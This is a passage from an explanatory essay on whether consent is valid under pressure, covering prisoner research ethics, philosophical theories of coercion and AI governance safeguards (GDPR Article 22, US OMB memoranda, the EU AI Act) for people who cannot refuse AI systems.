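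Delay can exclude prisoners from research as effectively as a ban. In the presentation *Justice-involved Populations and 45 CFR Subpart C*, OHRP policy analyst Gorey (2024) estimates that a consultation by the secretary takes six to nine months. Researchers can avoid the consultation by comparing two active treatments, but normally not if they run a riskier trial that compares a new treatment with the prison's usual care. That is unfortunate, because a comparison with usual care may be the most useful one where that care is poor. One federal trial that Gorey describes will compare two drugs for opioid addiction in about 600 patients and will not recruit anyone in jail or prison. There may be practical reasons for that, but addiction is one of the conditions that Subpart C associates with prisoners.

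The rules do allow treatment trials. Another study that Gorey describes assigns 240 adults in a large city jail to one of two forms of the addiction drug buprenorphine and continues their treatment after release. By the Institute of Medicine's count, OHRP disapproved six of the roughly 408 requests to certify prison research that it handled between January 2000 and October 2005. However, only four approvals were for research on conditions particularly affecting prisoners, the category that always requires a consultation. The count also does not include studies that researchers never proposed, or that they designed to leave prisoners out.

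Evans reports a more basic objection from Keramet Reiter, a criminologist at the University of California, Irvine, who argues that prisoners' basic needs must be met before anyone weighs a study's risks and benefits, because people without adequate care may join a study to get it. Nearly a quarter of Christopher's participants had felt desperate, very scared or extremely worried about what would happen if their illnesses went untreated. Lidz answers that almost all the research participants he works with have hard lives, and that this does not make it wrong to do research with them.

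It seems perverse to refuse a sick prisoner a promising treatment because the prison's own care is bad, so Lidz's case for allowing such trials is stronger than the case against them. But he told The Hastings Center, "I don't think informed consent protects subjects," and described it as a ritual that expresses respect for human dignity. If consent does not protect subjects, easier access to trials makes independent review more important.

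Recruiting people outside prison for the same trial could partly address both worries. In *Perceptions of persons deprived of liberty regarding tuberculosis vaccine research*, one man said he would be a guinea pig if researchers tested a vaccine only on prisoners, and that he would accept it only "if it were for everyone". The commission suggested in 1976 that a review board could require a study to include non-prisoners if the board suspected researchers had chosen prisoners because of the risk. The non-prisoners' willingness to join would also give the board direct evidence of which risks free people accept.

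## When does pressure make consent invalid?

Most of the prisoners in Christopher's study enrolled because they lacked good alternatives, though none felt coerced. Philosophers disagree about whether a lack of alternatives can invalidate consent when nobody has made a threat. The same disagreement arises whenever someone accepts an AI system mainly because refusing would be too burdensome.

One case helps to compare the competing views. An insurance company tells a claims clerk that, from next month, software will record their screen and score their attention. Staff must sign a consent form or lose their jobs. The clerk understands what the software does, dislikes it, and signs because the rent is due. It is unclear whether the clerk's signature makes the recording permissible.

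### Threats, offers and the baseline

Wertheimer (2014) argues in *Coercion and Undue Inducement in Recruitment* that only threats can coerce, because threats take options away and offers add them. His example is a trial that pays volunteers $3,000 to receive a vaccine and then drink a solution containing cholera. On his view, the offer does not coerce even volunteers who badly need the money, because it gives them an option they did not have before.

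*Payment in challenge studies*, a paper on trials that deliberately infect people, describes Wertheimer's two-part test for coercion. A proposal is coercive if it would leave the person worse off than they would otherwise be and they have no reasonable alternative to complying. The clerk's case probably meets the second condition. Whether it meets the first depends on the baseline, which is the situation we compare the threatened outcome with.

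The philosopher Robert Nozick compared a proposal with the "normal and expected course of events", as the encyclopedia entry *Coercive Wage Offers* explains. The clerk expected to keep an unmonitored job, so the company is making a threat. An applicant who first hears of the job and the software on the same day had no such expectation, so the same form is an offer. That seems odd, since the software will monitor both identically. A baseline of expectations can also reward bad behaviour. A manager who has always bullied staff could present a week without bullying as a favour and ask for something in return.

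Wertheimer and several other philosophers therefore use a moral baseline, which depends on what other people owe the person. *Paying Research Participants* (Largent and Fernandez Lynch, 2017) defines coercion as a threat to violate someone's rights, or to fail in an obligation to them, when they have no reasonable alternative but to comply. By this definition, the company has coerced the clerk if the clerk has a right to keep the job unmonitored, but not if the company may rightly dismiss anyone who refuses monitoring. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer allowed for several baselines and thought the choice depended on what was at issue.

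The company collected the clerk's signature to show that the monitoring was permissible, but nobody can tell whether the signature is valid consent until they know whether the company may dismiss people for refusing. That depends on what employers may demand, which the consent form cannot settle.

Still, there is a good reason to accept a moral baseline. In *Why does duress undermine consent?*, Dougherty (2019) imagines an unfashionable customer who wants to enter a struggling nightclub's VIP area. In one version, if the owner refuses, the customer will stop coming, which would cost the club $1,000. In the other, if the owner refuses, the customer will spread false rumours that would cost the club the same amount. The financial pressure is the same, but the owner's consent seems valid in the first version and invalid in the second, so the strength of the pressure cannot be the whole explanation.

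Dougherty argues that consent is normally invalid if a person gives it only because someone has attached a penalty to refusing, and the person can legitimately complain about how that penalty affects their choice. The person asking need not intend to pressure anyone. In another of his cases, someone lets a man pinch them because they have heard, correctly, that he smashes the glasses of people who refuse. Their consent is invalid even though the man has said nothing. The Belmont Report's definition of coercion would not cover this case because it requires an intentional threat. Similarly, a supervisor who is known, correctly, for punishing refusal can make an employee's consent invalid without mentioning the performance review.

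Millum (2013), in *Consent Under Pressure*, adds that a threat can be too weak to invalidate consent, such as a robber's threat to mock a victim who keeps their money. A strong threat may also be legitimate. If Flora tells her idle boyfriend she will leave him unless he pays rent, his consent to pay is valid, even though he might rather have a broken nose than lose her. Dismissal is clearly a strong enough threat to control the clerk's decision, so the dispute is again about whether the company may legitimately make that threat.

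### Does the clerk misjudge the risk?

Undue influence requires a different test from coercion. According to Largent and Wertheimer, in *Concerns Over Coercion and Undue Influence are Slowing the Pace of Valuable Clinical Research*, the two differ in kind, not just degree. A coerced person may act involuntarily but rationally, like someone who hands a wallet to a gunman, whereas a person under undue influence may act voluntarily but with a view of the risks and benefits that the reward has distorted.

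On this definition, the clerk is not under undue influence, because they see exactly what they are giving up. The company might instead drop the threat and offer £500 a year to anyone who accepts the software. Largent and Fernandez Lynch discuss paying a neighbour, Cate, to shovel snow. If shovelling would be reasonable for Cate without pay, it does not become unreasonable at $1,000. But if she has a heart condition that could make shovelling lethal, a large payment might lead her to take a risk that makes no sense by her own standards. By the same reasoning, the £500 would be a problem only for employees with a particular reason to avoid the software, such as a medical condition that their screen activity would reveal.

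But this reasoning depends on an earlier review. Largent and Fernandez Lynch have few concerns about payment because an IRB has already decided, without counting the money as a benefit, that taking part is reasonable for the people the study is aimed at. They worry mainly about people who lie to get in and people whose circumstances a board could not foresee, such as a concert pianist in a study that might numb the fingers. Usually, no comparable body has decided that the company's software is reasonable for claims clerks, so an employer that cites this work to defend a monitoring bonus would be applying its conclusion without the review it depends on.

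### When no alternative is acceptable

The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti argues that a choice is not voluntary if someone makes it because they have no acceptable alternative, judged by an objective standard of wellbeing. *The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn, 2008) retells her example. Daisy is free to leave her city, but it is surrounded by desert and she stays because she would die trying to cross it, so she does not stay voluntarily. Wendy is not free to leave her city because it is surrounded by an impenetrable fence, but she stays voluntarily because she likes it there.

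In a passage in Econlib's *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, Olsaretti likens a gunman's victim to a worker who takes any wage to escape severe hardship. In both cases, the lack of an acceptable alternative is what matters to her. On this view, if dismissal would leave the clerk destitute, the clerk did not sign voluntarily, whatever the company was entitled to do. A colleague with savings and two job offers who signed the same form because they don't mind the software did sign voluntarily, but the company cannot tell the two signatures apart.

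Whether someone acts voluntarily also depends on what they believe about their options. Colburn describes a bank manager who opens a safe because she believes a robber's gun is loaded, when it is empty. She had an acceptable alternative, but she acted because she thought she had none, so she did not act voluntarily. Similarly, even an unfounded fear of a bad review could make the agreement of the employee in Saha's example involuntary, but only if the feared outcome were, by Colburn's standard, a loss that it would be unreasonable to expect someone to bear. A mediocre review might not meet that standard, but one that leads to dismissal might. Colburn also counts only serious harm to the person choosing and to others whose wellbeing they treat as their own. Otherwise, a swimmer who saves a drowning baby because it would be wrong not to would be acting involuntarily. Olsaretti, in *The Concept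 of Voluntariness – A Reply*, accepts his point about beliefs but thinks the moral character of the options should also count.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz considers autonomy over a whole life instead of in a single choice. He argues that it requires an adequate range of options, and imagines a man trapped in a pit who can decide only such things as whether to eat now or later. The man makes choices all day but is not autonomous. The clerk has far more options, since they can look for other work and run the rest of their life. Prisoners are less likely to meet Raz's condition, because one institution sets most of their options.

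Professionals do not apply these ideas consistently. In *Money, Coercion, and Undue Inducement*, Largent, Grady and colleagues (2012) surveyed 610 US research-ethics professionals, more than half of whom had served on an IRB. As a general principle, 82% agreed that an offer of payment coerces people if it makes them feel they have no reasonable alternative but to take part. The researchers then described Mary, who has lost her job and joins a malaria vaccine study because she feels she has "no reasonable alternative". Only 24% thought she was coerced, while 64% thought the offer unduly influenced her.

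### Why the surgical patient's consent is valid

Wertheimer argues that a lack of acceptable alternatives does not amount to coercion. His example is a patient who agrees to an operation because the only alternative is death. Almost everyone thinks this consent is valid. If it were not, surgeons would wrong the patients who need them most by operating on them. Wertheimer adds that nobody describes a parent as coerced for taking an unpleasant job to support a family.

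He also gives an example of how using the word "coercion" loosely can cause harm. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania had planned to test a gene therapy on newborns with a disorder that is usually fatal in its severe form. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan argued that parents of dying infants could not give informed consent because they were "coerced by the disease of the child". The researchers were persuaded to use adults instead, who could consent for themselves. One of these adults was Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of the disorder, who died in 1999, four days after his injection.

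Olsaretti's account is compatible with the surgery example, because she designed it to show when people must bear the consequences of their choices. A surgeon may still operate on someone who had no acceptable alternative. But the company might make the same argument for recording the clerk, so the clerk's question remains open.

A better reply looks at how the person asking for consent is connected to the lack of options. *Consent, Threats, and Offers* (Kiener, 2019) describes an idea from Millum and Michael Garnett called coercion as subjection, which has three conditions. One person does something because it is their only way to avoid an outcome they consider unacceptably bad. A second person got them to do it by helping to make it the only way. The second person also acts at least partly for reasons that do not motivate the first. An ordinary surgeon did not cause the patient's illness,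 and both want the patient to live. The company, by contrast, made signing the clerk's only way to keep the job, and it wants productivity data that the clerk has no wish to provide.

Millum and Garnett nevertheless treat this kind of coercion as a harm that leaves consent valid, as long as nobody threatens to violate the person's rights. Kiener disagrees. He imagines a clinical researcher who threatens to report a man's drug crimes unless he joins a trial. Kiener considers the man's consent invalid because, although reporting crimes is legitimate, using the threat of a report to recruit a research subject is not. He reaches the same conclusion if the police are already investigating and the researcher offers to destroy a piece of evidence in return for the man joining. This is an offer because the man had no claim to that help, so on Kiener's view some offers also invalidate consent.

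Kiener's cases suggest checking whether what someone asks for is properly connected to what they hold over the other person. Recording how a claims clerk handles claims has some connection to the clerk's job, but recording the clerk's sleep or mood has much less. A manager who offered to overlook an expenses error in exchange for a signature would be similar to Kiener's investigator. Profit alone is not decisive, since surgeons also charge fees.

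David Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* applies a related test to wages, under which an offer can coerce if workers would strongly prefer some feasible alternative situation and capitalists are preventing them from having it. Lawrence Alexander objected that capitalists could always give their capital away, so nearly every wage offer would count as coercive. This objection is weaker in the insurance company's case because the alternative, the job the clerk had last month, is specific and plainly feasible. Where monitoring is indispensable, as it may be for someone handling dangerous materials, that alternative is no longer feasible and the employer has a stronger case.

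On balance, the clerk's signature should carry little weight. The company made the clerk choose between monitoring and dismissal, could have withdrawn that choice, and gains from the signature. The monitoring may be justified on other grounds, but the company would have to give them.

### Structural coercion

Now suppose every insurer in the region monitors its clerks. An applicant can decline any one job but cannot find one without monitoring, and no single employer has caused that. Theories that define coercion as a threat made by a person explain little about this case, so researchers have tried to account for it as structural coercion.

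The sociologist Jill Fisher introduced the term "structural coercion" in 2013 to describe how poor Americans join research to get care or income. *Structural coercion in the context of community engagement in global health research* gives her definition, in which the wider social, economic and political context "compels individuals to enrol in research", even if no researcher threatens anyone. Fisher notes that people may even join studies to protect themselves from the hardship around them, according to *The ‘empty choice’*, a sociological study of medical research in sub-Saharan Africa. Ann Cudd similarly argues that wage offers can be coercive because the structure of capitalism keeps workers from the resources they would need to do better. G. A. Cohen argues that each worker may be individually free to leave the working class while workers as a whole are not, since there is no way for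 all of them to leave. In the same way, a call-centre agent might find one of the few employers that does not record everything, but most agents could not.

If background hardship always made consent invalid, however, poor people could hardly agree to anything important, including a job that would make them less poor. Fisher's idea does not lead to this conclusion, because it does not imply that participants lack autonomy or misunderstand what they are joining. It is more useful for criticizing the conditions in which people consent than for testing whether a given person's consent is valid. Dougherty leaves the matter open but suggests asking which parts of their social environment people have to accept when they consent, and which they can still legitimately complain about. The applicant's complaint is probably about what the law lets insurers do, which no individual insurer can fully address.

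### How easily do people refuse?

Most of these theories require someone to judge how much pressure a person could withstand. Millum, for example, discounts threats that people could "reasonably be expected to resist". Experiments by the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers and the psychologist Vanessa Bohns suggest that outsiders judge this badly.

In a 2019 study, researchers asked laboratory participants to unlock their phones and hand them over for a search. EFF, a US digital-rights organisation, reports that 97% complied in one group of about 100 people and 90% in another. When the researchers asked separate groups, who did not face the request themselves, whether a reasonable person would agree to it, only 14% and 12% thought so.

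Those figures compare what people did with what others thought a reasonable person would do. *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (Sommers and Bohns, 2024) made a more direct comparison in three preregistered experiments by asking the people making predictions what they themselves would do. In the first, experimenters asked to read the search history on people's phones. Of those who only imagined the request, 27% said they would allow it, but 92% of those who faced it did. Bohns has said that two weeks passed before anyone refused. The second experiment found a similar gap for searches of bags and purses, and the third found it in a more representative sample, even when the researchers paid people for accurate predictions.

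Participants may have complied because they trusted a university researcher with their phones or did not care much what the researcher saw, so high compliance does not prove that anyone felt pressured. But people who faced the request reported feeling less free to refuse than those who imagined it, which indifference would not explain. The researchers call the pressure needed to get people to comply "shockingly minimal" in the University of Chicago Law School's *Roseanna Sommers on Consent, Privacy, and the Psychology of Compliance*.

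Outside the laboratory, about 88% of minority drivers agree to police searches, according to a figure EFF cites. Laboratory rates are similar, even though a police officer's request carries far more authority than an experimenter's.

The phone searches are not clearly wrong under any of the philosophical accounts. Nobody made a threat or offered an excessive reward, and refusing was an acceptable alternative. People seem to have complied partly because refusing a direct request is awkward. That may not be enough to invalidate consent, but it should make managers, judges and IRB members doubt their sense that someone "could just have said no". The experimenters also had no power over anyone's pay or grades. Refusal would presumably be even rarer if an employer, who has such power, made the same request.

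### Does money blunt attention to risk?

Regulators have worried a great deal that the opposite kind of pressure, an attractive reward, could make people stop looking at the risks. Ambuehl (2024), in *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making*, tested this by randomly offering 671 US undergraduates either $3 or $30 to eat whole insects, including mealworms and mole crickets. He let them choose between a video on why they might want to eat insects and one on why they might not.

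The higher payment did bias students' choice of video. At $30, 88.7% picked the encouraging one, compared with 81.2% at $3. Among students who could choose a video, the higher payment also raised the share willing to eat the insects from 38% to 71%. Students then had to look at, touch and smell the insects before stating the lowest price they would accept. A choice counted as a mistake if the student had agreed but now wanted more than the promised payment. About a fifth of choices were mistakes at $3, compared with just under a tenth at $30.

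A further, less favourable analysis, which allowed for the possibility that the first offer had influenced the later prices, found that the higher payment increased losses as well as gains. Even so, Ambuehl found no way of weighing losses against gains that would justify allowing the deal at $3 but banning it at $30. Results were similar in a second experiment, in which 406 people could accept €20 to €80 for risking the loss of €100. Many people made mistakes, but higher pay did not make the mistakes substantially more common or serious.

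Evidence from medicine matters too, because joining a drug trial is different from eating a cricket. The physician Scott Halpern and colleagues tested payments in a hypothetical trial and later, in a study published in 2021, in two real ones. In the real trials, the effect of payment on patients' willingness to join did not differ significantly between richer and poorer patients. Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026), in *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*, conclude from Halpern's and similar research that large incentives do not change how people perceive a trial's risks. They also cite a study suggesting that high pay may make people more cautious, perhaps because a generous offer looks suspicious.

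Al and colleagues still want to keep incentives small, and suggest a limit of €100 on top of expenses and compensation for time. They worry about someone who distrusts the researchers and badly wants to refuse, but cannot resist the money. Such a person might judge every risk correctly and still feel that the decision was not their own. The concern is reasonable, but Al and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence for it. They propose checking whether people who receive larger incentives regret joining or drop out more often. The same check would be fairly easy to do with an AI monitoring scheme.

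When an employer or school introduces an AI system, a modest reward for agreeing looks less troubling than a personal request from someone in charge. It would make more sense to work on letting people refuse privately than to debate the size of a gift voucher. Asking people anonymously whether they felt free to refuse would be better than relying on the impressions of the manager who made the request.

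Rewards can also become a source of pressure over time. A £500 bonus for accepting monitoring is an offer in its first year, but once a clerk depends on it to pay the rent, the company can threaten to take it away.

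## Which AI safeguards fail when users cannot refuse?

A patient who agrees to an operation because the alternative is death gives valid consent, but the surgeon learns almost nothing from it about how bad the operation will be for the patient, only that the patient prefers it to dying. Similarly, the claims clerk's signature may or may not make the recording permissible, but it is poor evidence that the recording does the clerk little harm.

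Consent to an AI system authorises its use and also signals whether it is harmful, because people tend to refuse things that hurt them. Many safeguards rely on this signal, even if nobody planned it. For example, a developer may notice that users are switching a feature off and conclude that something is wrong with it. When an institution compels people to use a system, it can still be argued that they authorised it, but the signal mostly disappears.

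### What a refusal rate can show

A hypothetical company offers monitoring software to 1,000 employees. The harm it does them is spread evenly from 0, which is barely noticeable, to 100, which is intolerable. Each employee knows how much the software would harm them and refuses it if that harm is greater than the harm from refusing.

If the burden of refusing is 5, perhaps because it takes an awkward email, 950 employees refuse. If the burden is 95, perhaps because refusers will probably lose their jobs, only 50 do. Refusals fall from 95% to 5% even though the software is the same.

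When the loss from refusing rises from 5 to 95, the average burden on employees rises from about 4.9 to 49.9. An employee's burden is the harm they bear if they accept the software or the loss they take if they refuse. If refusing means a loss of c, a share c/100 of employees accept and bear an average harm of c/2, while the rest refuse and lose c each, so the average burden is c − c²/200. Refusers' losses add 4.75 to the average in both cases, because 95% of employees losing 5 adds as much as 5% losing 95. The whole increase of 45 is therefore harm to employees who accepted the software.

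A manager who looked only at the sign-up sheet would think the software was popular. The sheet could look the same for a much less harmful product. If that product's harm ranged from 0 to about 5.3 and the refusal cost was 5, about 5% of employees would still refuse, although the average harm would be 19 times lower. A high refusal cost also makes improvements hard to see. Suppose the developer repairs the original software so that its harm ranges only from 0 to 10. With a refusal cost of 5, refusals drop from 95% to 50%, which anyone would notice. With a refusal cost of 95, they drop from 5% to zero, which could easily pass for chance in a small office.

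Real employees do not know exactly how much a system harms them, and some benefit from it. Refusing is also harder for some people than for others. If the people a system harms most also find it hardest to refuse, the signal is even worse than in the example. The autistic participant in Chowdhary and colleagues' discussions was in this position.

### Agreeing to terms

The most familiar safeguard is a notice followed by an "I agree" button. The developer or deployer describes the system, and anyone who dislikes the description is supposed to not use it. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) explains that the legal scholar Daniel Solove calls the US approach "privacy self-management".

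Pistilli and Trevelin mainly criticise the information people receive. A voice actor might agree to a company using their recordings for audiobooks, but a model trained on those recordings could also produce political endorsements or hate speech in the actor's voice. No notice could list everything the model might generate. Companies also infer things people never told them. The US retailer Target worked out which customers were pregnant from purchases such as unscented products and vitamins, and in one case sent advertisements for baby products to a teenager whose father did not know she was pregnant.

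Customers who can refuse a product face these problems too, but they can avoid a company on mere suspicion or leave after an alarming news report. A student whose university requires the product can do neither. The terms can also change after the student has agreed to them. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega et al., 2025) reports that companies have been quietly changing their terms of service so that they can train AI on more of their users' data.

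When users cannot practically refuse an AI system, clicking "I agree" shows at most that the notice appeared on their screen. The notice may still be useful to other people.

### Opting out of AI training

A training opt-out is a narrower choice, in which the user keeps the product but tells the developer not to train models on their data. This should be one of the easier refusals to make practical, since the user gives up nothing and a manager or lecturer doesn't need to know about it.

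However, the institution may choose for the user. US federal guidance advises agencies to write contracts that stop AI vendors from using federal data to train commercial products "without express permission from the agency". An agency that refuses permission protects everyone whose information is in the data, including people who would never have found an opt-out setting, but if it agrees, an individual's objection may have no effect. Meta's employees had even less protection, because their employer was also the developer that wanted the data.

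The right to withdraw consent may also fail when users object late. Pistilli and Trevelin write that once a model has learned from someone's data, removing that data's influence would require retraining the model completely, and even this may leave traces. They think AI developers are very likely failing to respect the rights to withdraw consent and delete data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. A student who is afraid to object until final grades are out may therefore be unable to get their data's influence removed from the model.

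Knodel and colleagues recommend that AI assistants in encrypted messaging apps should generally be off until the user turns them on. They also warn that consent is complicated in a group, since one person who turns on an assistant may expose everyone else's messages. At work, an opt-in default helps reluctant employees only if nobody in charge asks them to turn the feature on.

American actors bargained together through their union, SAG-AFTRA, which made agreements with two AI voice companies. The agreements let actors opt in or out and gave them some say over how the companies use their voices. They followed a nearly unanimous vote to authorise a strike. Pistilli and Trevelin are unsure how much the agreements protect actors, but an actor bargaining alone would probably have got less protection.

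EU law may also allow AI training on personal data without consent, because consent is only one of several legal grounds for using such data. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that EU member states agreed in October 2026 on changes that would make more personal data available for AI training. Developers could then use even sensitive data, subject to new safeguards.

### Asking for a human decision

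Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with exceptions. A company may automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

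Suppose a warehouse lets software decide which temporary workers get permanent jobs, and asks all of them to sign a consent form. If the signatures count as explicit consent, the ban in Article 22 of the GDPR no longer applies. But the GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and consent from workers hoping for a permanent job may well fail that test. The warehouse would then need another exception to the ban. Article 22 is unusual among these safeguards because it protects people more when pressure to consent is taken into account.

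The right to ask for human review is more likely to fail. A temporary worker would have to challenge the company's decision while hoping the company will hire them, and many would probably keep quiet. The right also covers only decisions that software makes alone. A call centre could argue that Article 22 does not apply because a team leader approves every score, although approving them all without looking should not be enough to avoid it.

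In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal weakened the test for when a contract makes an automated decision necessary. The change would have let a company use the contract exception even if a human could make the decision. This matters to people who cannot refuse because a company using that exception does not need their explicit consent to automation.

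Member states appear to have dropped the change from their first compromise text in early 2026 (EDRi, *Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). In June, two European Parliament committees published a joint draft that largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee text (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). Member states agreed their full negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

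White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that final negotiations cannot begin until the Parliament also has a position. The Parliament has paused its work because its largest group, the centre-right EPP, is divided, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a December 2026 update from the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies, and a weaker version seems less likely than it did a year ago.

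### The opt-out that US agencies briefly had to offer

In March 2024, the Biden administration's Office of Management and Budget required federal agencies to offer people a convenient way to opt out of some AI systems "in favor of a human alternative" where practicable. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, applied this requirement to AI that significantly affected people's rights. The memorandum presumed that this included AI used to monitor prisons, conduct workplace surveillance and detect cheating by students.

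Few other AI rules have come as close to requiring a comparable alternative. But agencies did not have to offer the opt-out for AI used solely for dealing with fraud, cybersecurity incidents or criminal investigations. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive the requirement if the human alternative would be less fair or the opt-out would cause the agency undue hardship. The memorandum called for a prominent and accessible opt-out but did not require the human route to be as fast as the automated one. Someone who needed a benefit payment within a week would probably stay with the AI if a human decision took two months.

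The opt-out requirement took effect on 1 December 2024, though agencies could ask for an extension of up to a year. About four months later, on 3 April 2025, the Trump administration replaced the memorandum with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025).

| Protection | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
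| Testing before use | Yes | Yes |
| Impact assessment and independent review | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring during use | Yes | Yes, where feasible |
| Human review and appeal | Where practicable | "When appropriate" |
| Feedback | Consultation with affected communities and the public | An option for users and the public to comment, where appropriate |
| Telling people that AI led to a decision against them | Yes | No |
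| Opting out in favour of a human | Where practicable | No |

Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, see the last two changes as a move from individual rights towards managing risk. But they are struck by how much the new administration kept, including the rule that agencies must stop using AI that does not meet the minimum requirements. Friedler contributed to the earlier memorandum, so is unlikely to be biased in favour of its replacement.

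For people who depend on an agency, losing the notice may be worse than losing the opt-out. Someone who needs a benefit might never have dared to opt out, but could still have appealed a denial. Although M-25-21 keeps the appeal, a person who gets no notice may not know that AI was involved, and so may not think to ask whether it misread their records.

M-25-21 exempts small, temporary pilot programmes from its minimum requirements on several conditions, including that people who may interact with the AI can opt in or out "when possible". The agency must also apply the usual requirements where practicable. Choice is therefore part of the justification for relaxing other protections. If a manager asks federal employees to join a pilot and they feel unable to decline, they may end up using an AI system that has had less testing.

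### Consenting to a test under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires consent for some experiments but not for ordinary use. Article 60 lets developers test high-risk systems, such as software for evaluating workers or students, in real-world conditions before putting them on the market. Article 61 requires developers to obtain freely given informed consent from test subjects. Developers must tell them how long the test will last and that they can refuse or leave at any time without being disadvantaged or giving a reason.

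If a developer wants to test performance-scoring software on 200 warehouse workers, and their manager hands out and collects the consent forms, most of the workers will probably sign. The Declaration of Helsinki requires a neutral person to seek consent in medical research when a participant depends on the researcher, but the Act has no such requirement. The Act requires appropriate protection for people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, but does not mention people who are vulnerable because their employer is the developer's partner in the test.

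Even if the workers' consent gives them little protection, Article 60 still protects them in other ways. The developer must submit a testing plan to a public authority for approval. Qualified people must oversee the test, which can normally last no more than six months and can be extended once by the same length. The developer must also be able to reverse or disregard the software's decisions, so a worker should not lose their job over a bad score during the test. An authority that doubted the workers' freedom to refuse could examine the plan more closely.

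As an exception, the law lets developers run tests for law enforcement without consent if asking for it would prevent the test. The test must not have any negative effect on the people involved, and the developer must delete their personal data afterwards. This limit on harm, which replaces consent here, would also make sense for tests on employees, in addition to asking for their consent.

The AI Act does not require the workers' consent when the warehouse buys and uses the finished software after the test. US research rules have the same gap, so the workers have more say over a six-month experiment than over a system that may score them for years.

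### Complaining to the people who chose the system

Complaining about a system can carry much the same risk as refusing it, even for someone who goes on using it. Employees who tell a manager that the new software is bad are criticising a decision that someone above them made, and the manager knows who they are.

If employees at the invented company also gave the false praise that Hale reported, their manager would have enthusiastic comments as well as a 95% sign-up rate.

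The feedback provisions in both US memoranda do not require anonymity. M-24-10 asked agencies to consult affected people about how opt-outs should work, and told agencies not to use the AI if they concluded from the feedback that it would do more harm than good. The later memorandum kept the duty to use feedback in decisions but dropped the instruction not to use such AI.

Complaints work better when they go to someone who has no power over the user, such as a union or a regulator. Even then, a complaint about a rare problem can identify the person who made it. If only one agent in a call centre has a particular accent, the employer can easily guess who reported that the software made errors with that accent.

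### Leaving for another product

Competition is supposed to protect customers by letting them leave. If people dislike a product, they stop paying for it, and its developer has to improve it or lose money.

Customers' ability to cancel or switch suppliers protects users less well when an institution buys the product and other people are subject to it. A call centre can cancel its scoring software but its agents cannot, and an error that reduces an agent's variable pay may cost the call centre nothing, or even save it money. Sometimes the buyer wants exactly what the user dislikes. If a prison buys a phone system with AI monitoring, prisoners' complaints that it listens to them will not make the prison switch suppliers.

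Ordinary customers cannot always leave easily either. Knodel and colleagues describe AI assistants that messaging companies build into their apps by default. A customer who dislikes an assistant may have to give up the whole app and their contacts on it. These companies are competing to add AI features, sometimes sacrificing existing features and profits, even though research suggests consumers can be quite sceptical of AI products.

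An institution can preserve some of the effect of competition through its contracts. The Executive Office of the President advises agencies to consider terms that prevent dependence on one vendor, and to monitor how well a product works after they buy it. Monitoring helps users if the agency measures how the product affects them. An agency that measures only cost and speed could renew a contract for a system that its users hate.

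### Safeguards that do not wait for a refusal

Testing a system before use can protect people whether or not they would have refused it. In the invented example, a test that measured harm directly would give an average of 50 whether refusing was easier or harder. Fixing the problem would also help the employees who were too frightened to object.

Logging also helps. If a call centre keeps the recordings and the scores, an auditor can compare scores across accents without waiting for an agent to complain. A duty to report incidents puts the burden on the deployer, which usually knows more than any single user. But deployers may prefer not to disclose their failures, so the reports need to go to someone outside the institution.

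Security limits can stop a deployer or developer from misusing data, whatever users have signed. At Meta, tighter access controls would have kept colleagues from seeing employees' private conversations, even though employees could not opt out of the recording. End-to-end encryption goes further because only the sender and intended recipients can read a message, so even the company that carries it cannot.

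Knodel and colleagues add that encryption protects people better when everyone has it by default. If only dissidents used an encrypted app, using it would mark someone as a dissident. At work, a privacy setting that only three employees have chosen likewise singles them out, which a limit covering all staff would avoid. But encryption does little against an employer that records the screen, because employees have to decrypt messages to read them.

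All of these safeguards still need someone to carry them out properly. Under both US memoranda, an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements, including testing, and the independent reviewer may work for the same agency. Testers can also miss harms they have not thought of. The Office of Management and Budget wanted tests to take account of feedback from employees and customers, which is sensible but brings back the problem of people being afraid to speak honestly. Confidential interviews by outsiders would help.

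Notice still partly works when users cannot refuse, because other people can act on it. If a call centre announces that AI scores its agents, a union can bargain over the scoring and a journalist can investigate it. If a dispute reaches court, the notice can show what the employer disclosed. Both US memoranda require most agencies to publish a list of their AI uses every year, which lets outsiders find systems that the people subject to them may not know about.

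The right to see their own data can also help people who cannot refuse. Uber drivers used GDPR requests to defend their rights as workers, as the German news site netzpolitik.org notes in *Digitaler Omnibus*. The same page cites a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the Commission's proposed changes would weaken employees' data rights. AK Europa objects that the Commission wants to relax companies' duties to inform people about how they use data. Relaxing those duties could do harm even though most people don't read privacy notices, because a union may need only one member to read a notice and pass it on.

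## What happens to consent when an employer requires an AI system?

An employer in the EU can rarely justify monitoring with signed consent forms, because European law assumes that an employee's agreement usually means little. Disputes there are mostly about whether the employer needs the data at all. Other places treat signed consent as a stronger justification, and Illinois lets an employer require it as a condition of the job.

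### Why European law distrusts an employee's yes

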